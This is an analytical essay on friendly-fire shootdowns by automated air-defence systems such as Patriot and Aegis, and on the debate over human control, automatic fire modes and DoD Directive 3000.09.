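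Crowe's standard is hard to defend if the aircraft might be an airliner. If an attack would kill 37 people, as the one on the Stark did a year earlier, and the aircraft might be carrying 290 civilians, then by the earlier formula a captain should fire only if he is at least 89 percent sure that the aircraft is hostile. Even if the attack would kill 290, he should be more than 50 percent sure. Crowe instead required evidence that the aircraft was not hostile, and the Pentagon cleared Rogers. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers never got the "clear evidence" he needed that the aircraft was not joining the attack.

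### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

One night 36 years later, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. The group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that Houthi forces launched from Yemen, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Gettysburg then fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Its first missile hit one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths.

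The Navy published a 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how this happened. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they tagged the two F/A-18s "unknown". They also wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, were working properly.

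Link 16 and IFF had both been failing for weeks. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, and TWZ reports that the IFF faults included old replies staying on the display and Mode 5 replies not appearing. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was out of order. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar was having trouble.

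Like the Tornado, the F/A-18s were returning on a path that can resemble a missile's. A crew that had lost sight of them and then detected them again could easily have mistaken them for missiles, as the Patriot computer did.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes two chances to correct the mistake. One operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced, and another recognised the jet from its radar emissions. The second operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the software. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources. The report supports his account of the radar coverage and the faulty IFF and data links, but public accounts of the report do not confirm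 what the two operators did.

Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and will not fire at a target that answers correctly, according to Station HYPO. The captain and the automatic check both depended on the same equipment, so one fault could defeat both. Eyer also says that ships in such an attack were to shoot down anything they had not positively identified as friendly. That rule is reasonable against cruise missiles. If a missile hit would kill 37 people, and the track could otherwise only be a jet with a crew of two, a 5 percent chance that it was a missile would justify firing. But under that rule, every friendly aircraft depends on working IFF or a working data link to avoid being shot down.

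### Nobody ordered a cease-fire

Published accounts do not specify how long the captain, Justin Hodges, had to decide. The two launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time. The strike group's legal officer noticed at 11:25 that the supposed missile was now marked with friendly symbols. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was following the fight for the strike group's commander, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, the Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

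A prompt order might have prevented the second launch, but there was at most about a minute to give one. The better opportunities came earlier. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Air Force Times reports that Hodges was surprised when commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group, and that he called his superiors to raise concerns. So he knew that more friendly jets were in the air than he had expected, though he evidently lost track of them.

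The Navy's statements emphasise different causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates who speak up and insist. It mentions neither the equipment nor the captain's decision, both of which the investigators covered. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command, partly for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, a form of automation bias. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had relieved Hodges in January 2025.

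This verdict is nearly the opposite of the one on Rogers, mostly because the Navy applied a different standard. In 1988 it judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, while in 2025 it judged Hodges by the "totality of information available" and by whether he could have understood his ship's faults beforehand. Rogers would probably have been judged more harshly under the later standard, since the correct altitude was on consoles a few steps away. Hodges might have been judged more leniently under the earlier one, because his crew and displays had given him a false picture.

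The equipment needed correcting regardless of who was at fault. According to TWZ, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to address Aegis software faults. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

No published account gives the Aegis setting that night. The investigators focused on the captain's decision, which makes Auto-Special, the fully automatic setting, unlikely. The ship also targeted a third jet without shooting, which fits a less automatic setting, though a change in the track could also explain it.

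### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. Central Command first attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean missiles fired from the ground.

Within days, the Wall Street Journal gave a different account, reporting that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the three jets (The Daily Beast, *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S*, 2026). According to Zougla's *Wall Street Journal*, a Greek news summary, the newspaper relied on three people who knew the inquiry's first findings, and Reuters could not verify the story. Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved.

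The same sources said that the Kuwaitis were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. The most important unknown is whether the pilot identified the jets himself or a ground controller gave him targets already marked as hostile. If the controller did, the pilot was in much the same position as a Patriot crew looking at the wrong symbol. If he identified them himself, he had more freedom to question the identification. It is also not public how long he had, whether he queried their IFF or whether he could see them.

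Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged in Operation Epic* (2026), published in May, states as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible for the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait. The Congressional Research Service list it describes, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), was later updated and says only that friendly fire destroyed the jets. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026), a Brazilian report from 24 September, says that experts who studied images of the incident concluded that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one F-15E. No final finding had appeared by then, and the misidentification was still only partly explained.

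If the Journal's sources are right, the case is strong evidence against the idea that a person's decision is enough to prevent fratricide. A fighter pilot chose to fire three times and did not reconsider after the first launch. One wrong identification of the formation would account for all three launches, though, so they were not separate judgements.

### What the cases share with 2003

In all these cases the people involved had good reason to expect an attack. The Patriot crew had shot down a ballistic missile the night before the Tornado's loss. The Vincennes was already under attack from gunboats, the Gettysburg had just been fighting off missiles and drones, and the Kuwaitis had just seen an Iranian drone get through. A real threat makes an unknown track more likely to be hostile, but it also makes people less willing to accept evidence that it is friendly.

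Someone nearby often had better information than the person who fired:

| Case | Evidence against the identification | Why it did not prevent the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Neighbouring Patriot units saw no missile | Their radars may not have been positioned to see one |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Consoles on the ship, and the crew of the Sides, showed a climbing aircraft | Officers relied on spoken reports, and the Sides did not challenge them |
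| Gettysburg, 2024 | Others in the strike group could see that the jets were friendly | Equipment had failed, and the warnings came too late or went unheard |

Too little is known about the Kuwait case to include it. In the other three, requiring a human decision could have helped only if the evidence had reached the person deciding. Adding people did not achieve this on the Vincennes, where an experienced officer received the false report and repeated it.

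### The errors that people prevented

These cases show that people with authority over the shot can still make the mistake that their authority is meant to prevent. The cases cannot show how often people prevent it, because investigators study the aircraft that were hit, and a correct decision not to fire usually leads to no inquiry.

A few decisions not to fire are on record. Alpha Battery's officers spared the second F/A-18 in 2003, and the captain of the Sides judged Flight 655 harmless. According to Fogarty, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the airliner's loss, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were commercial flights. A challenge is only a radio call, so the 150 is not a count of mistaken shots avoided. Challenges could also be dangerous, as on 8 June 1988, when a British Airways flight turned at a US frigate's request and nearly hit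 another airliner.

The Navy could collect some of the missing evidence. The Vincennes's tapes recorded, second by second, what many of its operators saw and which buttons they pressed. Similar records from other ships would show when a crew had a track ready to engage but did not fire. Investigators would still have to find out what each track was and whether the ship would have fired at it without a person making the decision.

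## Changes to Patriot, its crews and the rules since 2003

The broadest advice on what to change after the Patriot shootdowns came from the Defense Science Board, whose task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. It rated Patriot's defence against Iraqi ballistic missiles "a substantial success", with eight interceptions it could confirm and a ninth that was probable. It also identified three shortfalls behind the fratricides:

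- Mode 4 IFF had worked very poorly. The Board wanted the military to repair it and to add safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.
- Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar planes had no common picture of the sky. They lacked the links to exchange tracks routinely and a dependable way to match one system's tracks with another's.
- Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and its operators had learned to trust the software. The Board thought heavy missile attacks would call for such a design, but Iraq had fired few missiles into a sky full of friendly aircraft.

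To correct the automatic protocol, the Board asked for more operator control through changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley quotes unclassified extracts from the full report, in which the Board urged a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time, so it was asking crews to do more when they would have the least time.

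Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more say without slowing the process much. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the Board's complaint, which was largely about the design.

The Board also counted on Patriot gradually turning into MEADS by about 2015. MEADS was a system developed with Germany and Italy, and its batteries would have three radars covering every direction. The Pentagon instead decided not to field MEADS and ended its part in the development in 2013, according to *Patriot* (2013) by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E reports each year on how weapons perform in tests, and its entries on Patriot are the best public record of what the Army did with the Board's advice.

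### The 2006 test

The Army wrote a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), largely to correct faults that had surfaced in Iraq. It tested the software from August to November 2006 and ran more simulations in early 2007. Patriot hit its targets, two ballistic missiles and a cruise missile, in all three flight tests, DOT&E reported in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* (2007).

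Hawley's team evaluated the soldiers' side of the test, and his account is much less encouraging. Simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. Many of the human errors of 2003 also recurred.

He gives no count, so nobody can compare the test with the 18 percent figure from the war. The test also cannot separate the software's faults from the crews'. In the year before the test, Hawley's team had warned that soldiers were completing the training events without reaching the required performance. Testers then rewrote some of the events to work around weak crews, which probably made the results look better than they should have.

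The Army's simulator could not easily reproduce two of the conditions behind the 2003 losses. The Army had only one simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not show how neighbouring radars interfere with each other. In the 2006 edition of *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP*, DOT&E asked the Army to make its simulators model IFF, and the request was still open a year later. A simulator without IFF could not show how a crew would handle a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

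The results on shared awareness were better. A joint demonstration during the test showed a "marked improvement" in how Patriot worked with other air defence systems since the previous demonstration in 2002, although DOT&E said some problems remained.

Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise that someone would fix the problems later. He writes that the request to release it mostly ignored the failings of crews and training. The Army's rules made those failings easy to ignore. When a test exposes a hardware or software fault, the programme manager must submit a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator tracks its progress. Other commands are responsible for training faults, and the evaluator concluded that it could not require a plan from them. An operator's mistake in a test could therefore become a "training issue" for which no one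 was accountable.

### Moving the decision to the battalion

The test also tried out a Fire Coordination Center, a new part of the battalion's command post that resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. If it succeeded, the decision to fire would move to this centre from the crews in the batteries and the battalion's small control station. Hawley reports that the reason for the change was that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements on their own. The centre had to give decision-makers a better picture, and do so in time, but the 2006 test was a poor check of this because the crews were undertrained.

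Moving the decision to the battalion would have changed little by itself in 2003. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to its battalion, so extra staff there would have known no more about the aircraft than the lieutenant did. In the F/A-18 case, the fatal order already came from the battalion. Extra staff help if they have evidence that the battery lacks, such as tracks from other sensors or the day's flight plans, and if someone is assigned to check it.

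In 2017 Hawley listed extra oversight of firing decisions among the changes the Army had made. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

### Training

Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach soldiers how to query the system when they doubt its classification. In 2007 Hawley's team was working on a demonstration of new training methods with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which had shot down the F/A-18. Hawley called the demonstration "a tentative first step".

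The courses did not get much longer, however. Hawley wrote in 2017 that most of the changes were additions to old curricula, and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. DOT&E found in 2007 that PDB-6 demanded more expertise for some tasks than the Army's training standard provided. In 2013 it judged training inadequate for complex engagements and said the same had been true in the tests of PDB-6 and its successor, PDB-6.5. Before the next test, of PDB-7, the Army moved many of the unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy.

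DOT&E's *Patriot* (2016) repeated the finding. By then the office had a list of requests that the Army had not met, several of them about the conditions of 2003.

| What DOT&E asked the Army to do | On its list by | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Test Patriot in joint exercises with many types of aircraft | 2005 | Still open |
| Fire at a realistic anti-radiation missile in a flight test | 2007 | Put off until 2021 |
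| Train operators better | 2013 | Still open |
| Use test units with a realistic mix of skill | 2013 | Still open |

The joint exercises matter most for preventing fratricide. A test range with a handful of targets is much emptier than the sky over Iraq was, and a crew can't show that it recognises friendly aircraft when few are flying. DOT&E first made the request in the 2005 edition of *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP*, two years after the shootdowns, and was still making it eleven years later.

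### False tracks, anti-radiation missiles and Mode 5

The Army has kept working on the software's errors. PDB-8, which it began testing in 2015, was meant to improve identification and "mitigate false tracks", so false tracks were still a problem more than a decade after the war. In developmental tests, Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. Its training software also sometimes produced spurious alerts, whereas in 2003 Raytheon's trainer could not be made to reproduce false tracks.

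The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, killing its crew, thought they were firing at an anti-radiation missile. This has been the hardest threat to test Patriot against. The Army's test plan required a flight test against a realistic target. By 2006 the Army had obtained a suitable one from the Navy, but it then diverted the target to a more urgent use. The test was due in December 2007, and in 2016 the Army postponed it to 2021 because it had no target.

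According to DOT&E's *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP* (2008), Patriot did at least detect and track the target, but an operator had to classify it manually as an anti-radiation missile, and the operators made procedural errors. The manual step could mean that the computer failed to recognise a real missile after the Army tightened its criteria, or that the Army now left this classification to people, as the Board would have wanted. Either way, the one public test of the situation most like the Tornado's shows that the operators' part was not yet reliable.

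Mode 5 was the long-term answer to the Board's complaint about identification, but integrating it into Patriot took a long time. Mode 5 in PDB-8 sent too many queries and worked less well than in PDB-7. The Army corrected the software and planned to check the correction in an operational test that began in September 2016. DOT&E (2018) reported that data from that test supported the decision to field PDB-8, but the office's full findings, issued in April 2018, are classified.

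A better mode doesn't remove the dependence on equipment, as the Mode 5 faults aboard the USS Gettysburg showed in 2024.

### One network for all the radars

The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is the Army's main answer to the problem of the battery that is "very much alone". Until now a Patriot radar, its control station and its launchers have formed a closed set. IBCS puts Patriot radars and launchers on one network with the Army's smaller Sentinel surveillance radars, and soldiers direct them all from shared operations centres. In a flight test in November 2015, a Patriot interceptor destroyed a low-flying cruise missile using data from a distant Sentinel radar.

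If IBCS had existed in 2003, it could have shown the lieutenant who fired on the Tornado any unidentified aircraft that neighbouring units were tracking in the same place. It might also have helped prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, because a different type of radar would be unlikely to produce the same false track at the same moment.

Linking sensors can also spread errors, because the computer has to decide which tracks from different radars belong to the same object. If it merges tracks wrongly, every connected unit would see the kind of false agreement that misled two batteries the night the F/A-18 was shot down.

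How well IBCS does this is not public. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* (2023), the Army tested it from August 2021 to October 2022 in simulations, live air operations and three missile flights. DOT&E assessed whether soldiers could use it to detect, identify and engage threats, and put its findings in a classified report. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in April 2023, but DOT&E still wanted the Army to demonstrate that it had corrected the deficiencies. The 2024 edition changed neither the evaluation nor the request.

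The Army planned to check those corrections in a follow-on test. In October 2025 it reported that soldiers had intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a flight that was part of that test (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). The intercepts show that the network can guide a battery to real targets, but they are little evidence of whether it keeps a battery from firing at friendly aircraft.

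A new radar, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, is meant to follow. It covers all directions, whereas Patriot's present radar faces one way, and it will share its data through IBCS. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, part of the annual report published in March 2026, calls it "not currently suitable" because it has poor reliability and is slow to set up and pack away. DOT&E had too little data to judge its performance against tactical ballistic missiles or its survivability against anti-radiation missiles. The Army has moved the decision on full-rate production to late in fiscal year 2028.

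### Who may approve a shot

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, and it still held the authority for every Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

An air commander knows better than a battery which aircraft are flying, but asking for approval takes time. The crews at Al Udeid in June 2025 expected to have about two minutes to succeed or fail, and sending a request to an air headquarters and waiting for the answer would take much of that. Commanders can avoid this delay by approving a class of target in advance, such as any ballistic missile heading for the base during an expected attack. But that approval covers anything the computer classifies as a ballistic missile, and in 2003 that included a false track where there was no missile.

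### Patriot errors after 2003

Most of the public evidence of later errors comes from tests. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. Tests help reveal mistakes because observers are watching for them, but they don't show how often a crew would make them in a war.

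The best-known allegation of Patriot friendly fire in combat since 2003 comes from Ukraine, which lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, during a large Russian missile and drone attack on 26 August 2024. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, claimed that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot the jet down because units failed to coordinate. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of discrediting the military, and President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him four days after the crash. Her claim is plausible, since a fighter hunting cruise missiles flies among the targets the batteries are shooting at. But a politician's statement is much weaker evidence than an inquiry's finding, and Oleshchuk's dismissal does not confirm her claim.

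Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, but later accounts suggested that a fighter pilot shot the aircraft down, so current evidence does not support counting them as Patriot shootdowns.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's general policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode, Phalanx, and Aegis in Auto-Special all fit that definition.

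New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The 2023 text exempts several kinds, including operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". This exemption covers static defence of manned installations and onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2012 version had a similar exemption and ruled out selecting people as targets.

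The clause clearly covers a Phalanx gun on a destroyer, and it covers a Patriot battery guarding an air base almost as clearly. It is less clear whether it covers a battery that moves forward to protect troops in the field. The restriction to materiel targets offers pilots little protection, because crewed aircraft, including the two that Patriot destroyed in 2003, also count as materiel.

The exemption also depends on the weapon's purpose, and the computer may misidentify its target. The false track near Karbala looked like a time-critical attack. The directive's safeguard against such errors is supervision, which it defines as an operator's ability to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The tactical director in 2003 formally had that ability, but only for the few seconds the interceptors were in the air.

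The exemption covers only the senior review. The directive still requires realistic testing, adequate training and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For Patriot, the Army meets those requirements through its ordinary testing and training process, which left no one responsible for fixing the training faults of 2006. Senior reviewers might have asked harder questions about crews, but their review would have come too late for Patriot, which the Army fielded in 1984.

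### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called that year for a binding treaty by 2026. The conference is now a few weeks away, and no such treaty exists. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

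Much of the discussion has followed a two-part approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Automatic air defences would probably be regulated. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed its own version in 2021. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and allow others under conditions such as aiming only at objects that are military by nature, limiting where and for how long the weapon operates, and ensuring that a person can step in.

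Automatic fire at missiles easily meets the Red Cross's first condition because missiles are military by nature. An Aegis captain who switches on a doctrine statement for one bearing during an attack already observes something like the limits on place and time. Patriot batteries often defend cities and airports, so they would have more difficulty meeting another condition, that such weapons operate only where no civilians are present.

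## The argument that speed requires automatic fire

Defenders of automatic modes seldom set out their whole case in one place. Captain Galluch's account of Aegis, the US Army's manuals and Hawley's remarks on ballistic missiles together supply something like this:

1. Some attacks leave less time than a person needs to decide.
2. Failing to fire at those attacks costs more than an occasional wrong shot.
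3. The system classifies tracks well enough in the conditions in which crews use it.
4. A supervisor can stop the wrong shots that remain.

Commanders may therefore let the system fire automatically while a person supervises it.

The conclusion applies only to targets for which all four premises are true. If supervisors can stop wrong shots only at targets slow enough for a person to judge, no target meets all four premises, and the argument does not justify automatic fire at any of them.

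### Targets that allow no delay

The first premise holds best for fast missiles at sea and short-range ballistic missiles. The faster sea-skimming missile in the worked example left an officer 12 seconds, and a FROG-7 could arrive before a slow Patriot crew had launched. Crews have minutes to respond to an aircraft at medium altitude.

The defender's own aims change these numbers. The Defense Science Board considered Iraq's missiles of 2003 relatively slow, but thought they still strained Patriot somewhat because the coalition wanted to protect large areas and, for fear of chemical warheads, to intercept high up. If a missile falls at 1,500 m/s and the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, raising the interception from 5 km to 15 km means the crew must launch about 17 seconds earlier. A commander who expects only conventional warheads could give the crew that time back by accepting lower interceptions.

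The Tornado is the hard case because the Patriot crew thought they were facing an anti-radiation missile, which can be very fast. If a battery first tracks such a missile at 30 km, with the same interceptor and 5 km limit as in the ship example, the crew has about 15 seconds to decide after the system's reaction time if the missile flies at 900 m/s, and about 70 seconds if it flies at 300 m/s. The Tornado was probably flying at about the slower speed, so the Patriot crew had about a minute and could probably have taken longer. The symbol on their screen showed only the category of weapon, so they treated a slow track as urgently as the fastest weapon in that category.

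The time available therefore has to be judged for each track, and Patriot's computer already does this when it calculates the time to last launch. An automatic mode that held fire until that time had almost run out would give the crew as much time as the target allowed. An Aegis captain can do something similar by setting a short range in a doctrine statement. If the battery waits, it loses the chance of a second shot, and a chemical warhead may burst closer to the people below. These drawbacks are small for a single slow track with little else on the screen.

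A saturation attack makes a stronger case for automatic modes than a single fast missile does. An operator might have a minute to deal with one missile, but if ten arrive together, that minute allows six seconds for each. Even critics of Patriot's automatic mode, such as Hawley, accept it for such attacks.

The need for speed is a good reason to have an automatic mode but a weaker reason to leave it on. Iraq's nine missiles came over 13 days. The Navy keeps its saturation doctrine as a package that the crew can activate when a raid comes. A raid may still arrive before anyone recognises it. The Stark's crew spent their two minutes finding out that they were under attack. But a commander who fears a surprise can switch to automatic for the hours of greatest danger and switch back afterwards.

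### What a wrong shot costs

By the earlier estimates, a wrong shot kills 10 people. Failing to intercept a ballistic missile kills 28, or 1,000 if the warhead is chemical, and failing to intercept an anti-radiation missile kills between 3 and 13. The second premise therefore holds for ballistic missiles, by a wide margin for chemical ones, but is doubtful for anti-radiation missiles. A crew can also respond to an anti-radiation missile by switching off the radar, although some of these missiles store the radar's location.

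A large cost of missing justifies firing on thin evidence, which a person can do as readily as a computer. The case for automatic fire needs a narrower comparison. Its benefit is the missiles that a crew ordering each shot would have engaged too late, and its cost is the wrong shots that the same crew would have refused. Let *m* be the number of real missiles, *q* the share the crew would engage too late, *w* the number of wrong shots the computer would make, and *s* the share of those the crew would refuse. Automatic fire saves more lives when

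*q* × *m* × L_miss > *s* × *w* × L_false

For ballistic missiles in 2003, *m* was 9 and *w* was 1 (the F/A-18). Even on the generous assumption that the crew would have refused that shot, automatic fire comes out ahead if they would have been late for more than 4 percent of the conventional missiles, so one late launch in nine would be enough. For anti-radiation missiles *m* was zero, so automatic fire does not come out ahead at any value of *q*.

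Nobody knew those totals in advance, and the calculation leaves out how a wrong shot affects the defence. After Nathan White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire. If such a restriction lets even one later conventional missile through, the wrong shot has caused 38 deaths instead of 10. Automatic fire would then be better only if the crew were late for 15 percent of the missiles, or two of the nine. The confidence a crew needs before firing at a conventional missile would also rise, from 26 percent to 58 percent.

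### The same battery under two skies

A hypothetical Patriot battery, with one crew and one version of the software, faces ten conventional ballistic missiles over a month. The computer identifies all ten but also misidentifies one in every 1,000 friendly flights as a missile. The interceptors never miss. In automatic mode, the battery fires in time at everything the computer identifies as a missile. In semi-automatic mode, the crew refuse four out of five shots at friendly aircraft, but their checking makes them too late to engage one of the ten missiles.

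The example compares three versions of the same month for the battery, with no friendly flights overhead, with 1,000, and with 5,000. All the figures are invented except the 28 and 10 deaths used earlier.

| Friendly flights | Wrong shots in automatic | Share of automatic shots that are wrong | Deaths in automatic mode | Deaths in semi-automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 28 |
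| 1,000 | 1 | 9% | 10 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 33% | 50 | 38 |

With no friendly aircraft to hit, the crew's checks can only do harm. With the same battery and about 3,500 friendly flights, the two modes lead to equal loss of life, and beyond that the checks save more people than they lose. If the incoming missiles carried chemical warheads, automatic mode would save more lives until about 125,000 flights, three times the number the coalition flew over Iraq in 30 days.

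The premise that the system classifies "well enough" therefore depends partly on what is in the sky. A manufacturer can measure how often the computer mistakes a friendly flight for a missile, but that figure alone cannot establish how many of a battery's shots will be wrong. In the 2003 war, thousands of aircraft flew around the batteries. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, only the right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A battery could therefore hit an aircraft only by mistaking it for a missile or by firing at a missile that wasn't there.

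Even with no aircraft nearby, a battery wastes interceptors if it fires at a false track produced by radar interference. This waste matters in a saturation attack, because a battery with eight launchers of four missiles each, firing two missiles per target, would run out after 16 targets.

Commanders can also reduce the number of aircraft near a battery by closing a block of airspace for ten minutes after a launch warning or by routing returning aircraft around the battery's sector. A working data link has much the same effect because it marks aircraft as friendly, leaving fewer for the computer to mistake. However, CNA (2017), a US defence research organisation, found that the military's persistent trouble connecting its systems raises the risk of fratricide, and warned that the trouble could be worse with autonomous systems. In a later study, CNA (2018) argued that any evaluation of a weapon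 should consider where and for what mission forces use it. The figures in the table support this argument.

### Supervising in the same seconds

To stop a wrong shot, a supervisor must judge whether the track is really a missile, and an operator in semi-automatic mode must make the same judgment before ordering the shot. If a target leaves too little time for the operator, it leaves barely enough for the supervisor. The claim that people are too slow to fire is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that they can intervene.

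The supervisor gets slightly more time because the crew can abort an interceptor in flight, but in the ship example this added only five seconds.

Paul Scharre offers a different defence of supervision, arguing that its main value is to prevent the next mistake. In the U.S. Army's *Critical thinking with Paul Scharre*, he imagines sailors putting an Aegis ship in Auto-Special, pointing it at enemy territory and leaving the ship. He considers this a different order of risk from any recorded case, because the people aboard real ships and in Patriot batteries could take back control after an accident.

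Echo Battery's conduct on 3 April 2003 supports him. Its officers held fire when their screen showed 15 supposed ballistic missiles. An unmanned battery with its launchers ready might have fired at all of them. But a crew can stop a series of wrong shots only if they know the first one was wrong, and the night before, the crews had celebrated what they thought was a successful interception. USS Gettysburg launched at a second F/A-18 within about a minute of launching at the first.

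A fast weapon can also be supervised in name but not in practice. A sailor can switch off Phalanx at any time, but cannot notice a mistake and stop the gun before a two-second burst ends. In testimony published by his think tank, CNAS (2015), Scharre treated a task as fully autonomous when "the person cannot intervene". By that test, Phalanx is supervised over a whole watch but fully autonomous during a mistaken burst.

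*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more pessimistic. It describes supervision under realistic conditions as "rubber-stamping", because operators defer to the machine and have too little time to do otherwise. Alpha Battery's officers, who held fire on the wingman's jet, are a counterexample, but they had more time than Echo's. Their case shows that supervision can work in slower engagements but doesn't show whether it can work in the fastest ones.

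### The case that control has become meaningless

The fullest version of this criticism is Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four records of shootdowns, including those of Patriot and USS Vincennes. They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate at the speed and complexity at which the systems work, and "control" has come to mean less over time as each upgrade has shifted a little more of the work to the computer. They describe the operator's remaining role as minimal but impossibly complex.

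The most recent case that supporters of automatic fire cite is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a short-range air defence system, and killed all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq. Its commanders had told crews that cruise missiles were coming. The operator tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and by Iran's account had about ten seconds to decide.

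The airliner was flying in a civilian corridor at a normal speed and height for an airliner. Bode and Watts could not establish whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. They think manual is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that it should not have met the computer's criteria. If so, people misidentified the aircraft, as they did on the Vincennes. The case is evidence that ten seconds is too short for a frightened crew to judge well, but it does little to show that automation caused the mistake.

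Bode and Watts say that for control to be meaningful, an operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the computer's choice, which includes having access to information from other sources. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the first kind of understanding and most of the second. Echo's crew knew about false tracks, but all the information they checked on 2 April came from the same track.

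These demands are sensible for a Patriot crew but impossible for Phalanx, because nobody can question a choice that the gun makes and carries out in two seconds. Bode and Watts regard control at the moment of firing as decisive, so their standard, applied strictly, would rule out the gun's automatic mode. CNA argues instead that people control autonomous weapons best across the whole targeting process. Whether automatic fire can ever count as controlled depends largely on which view is right.

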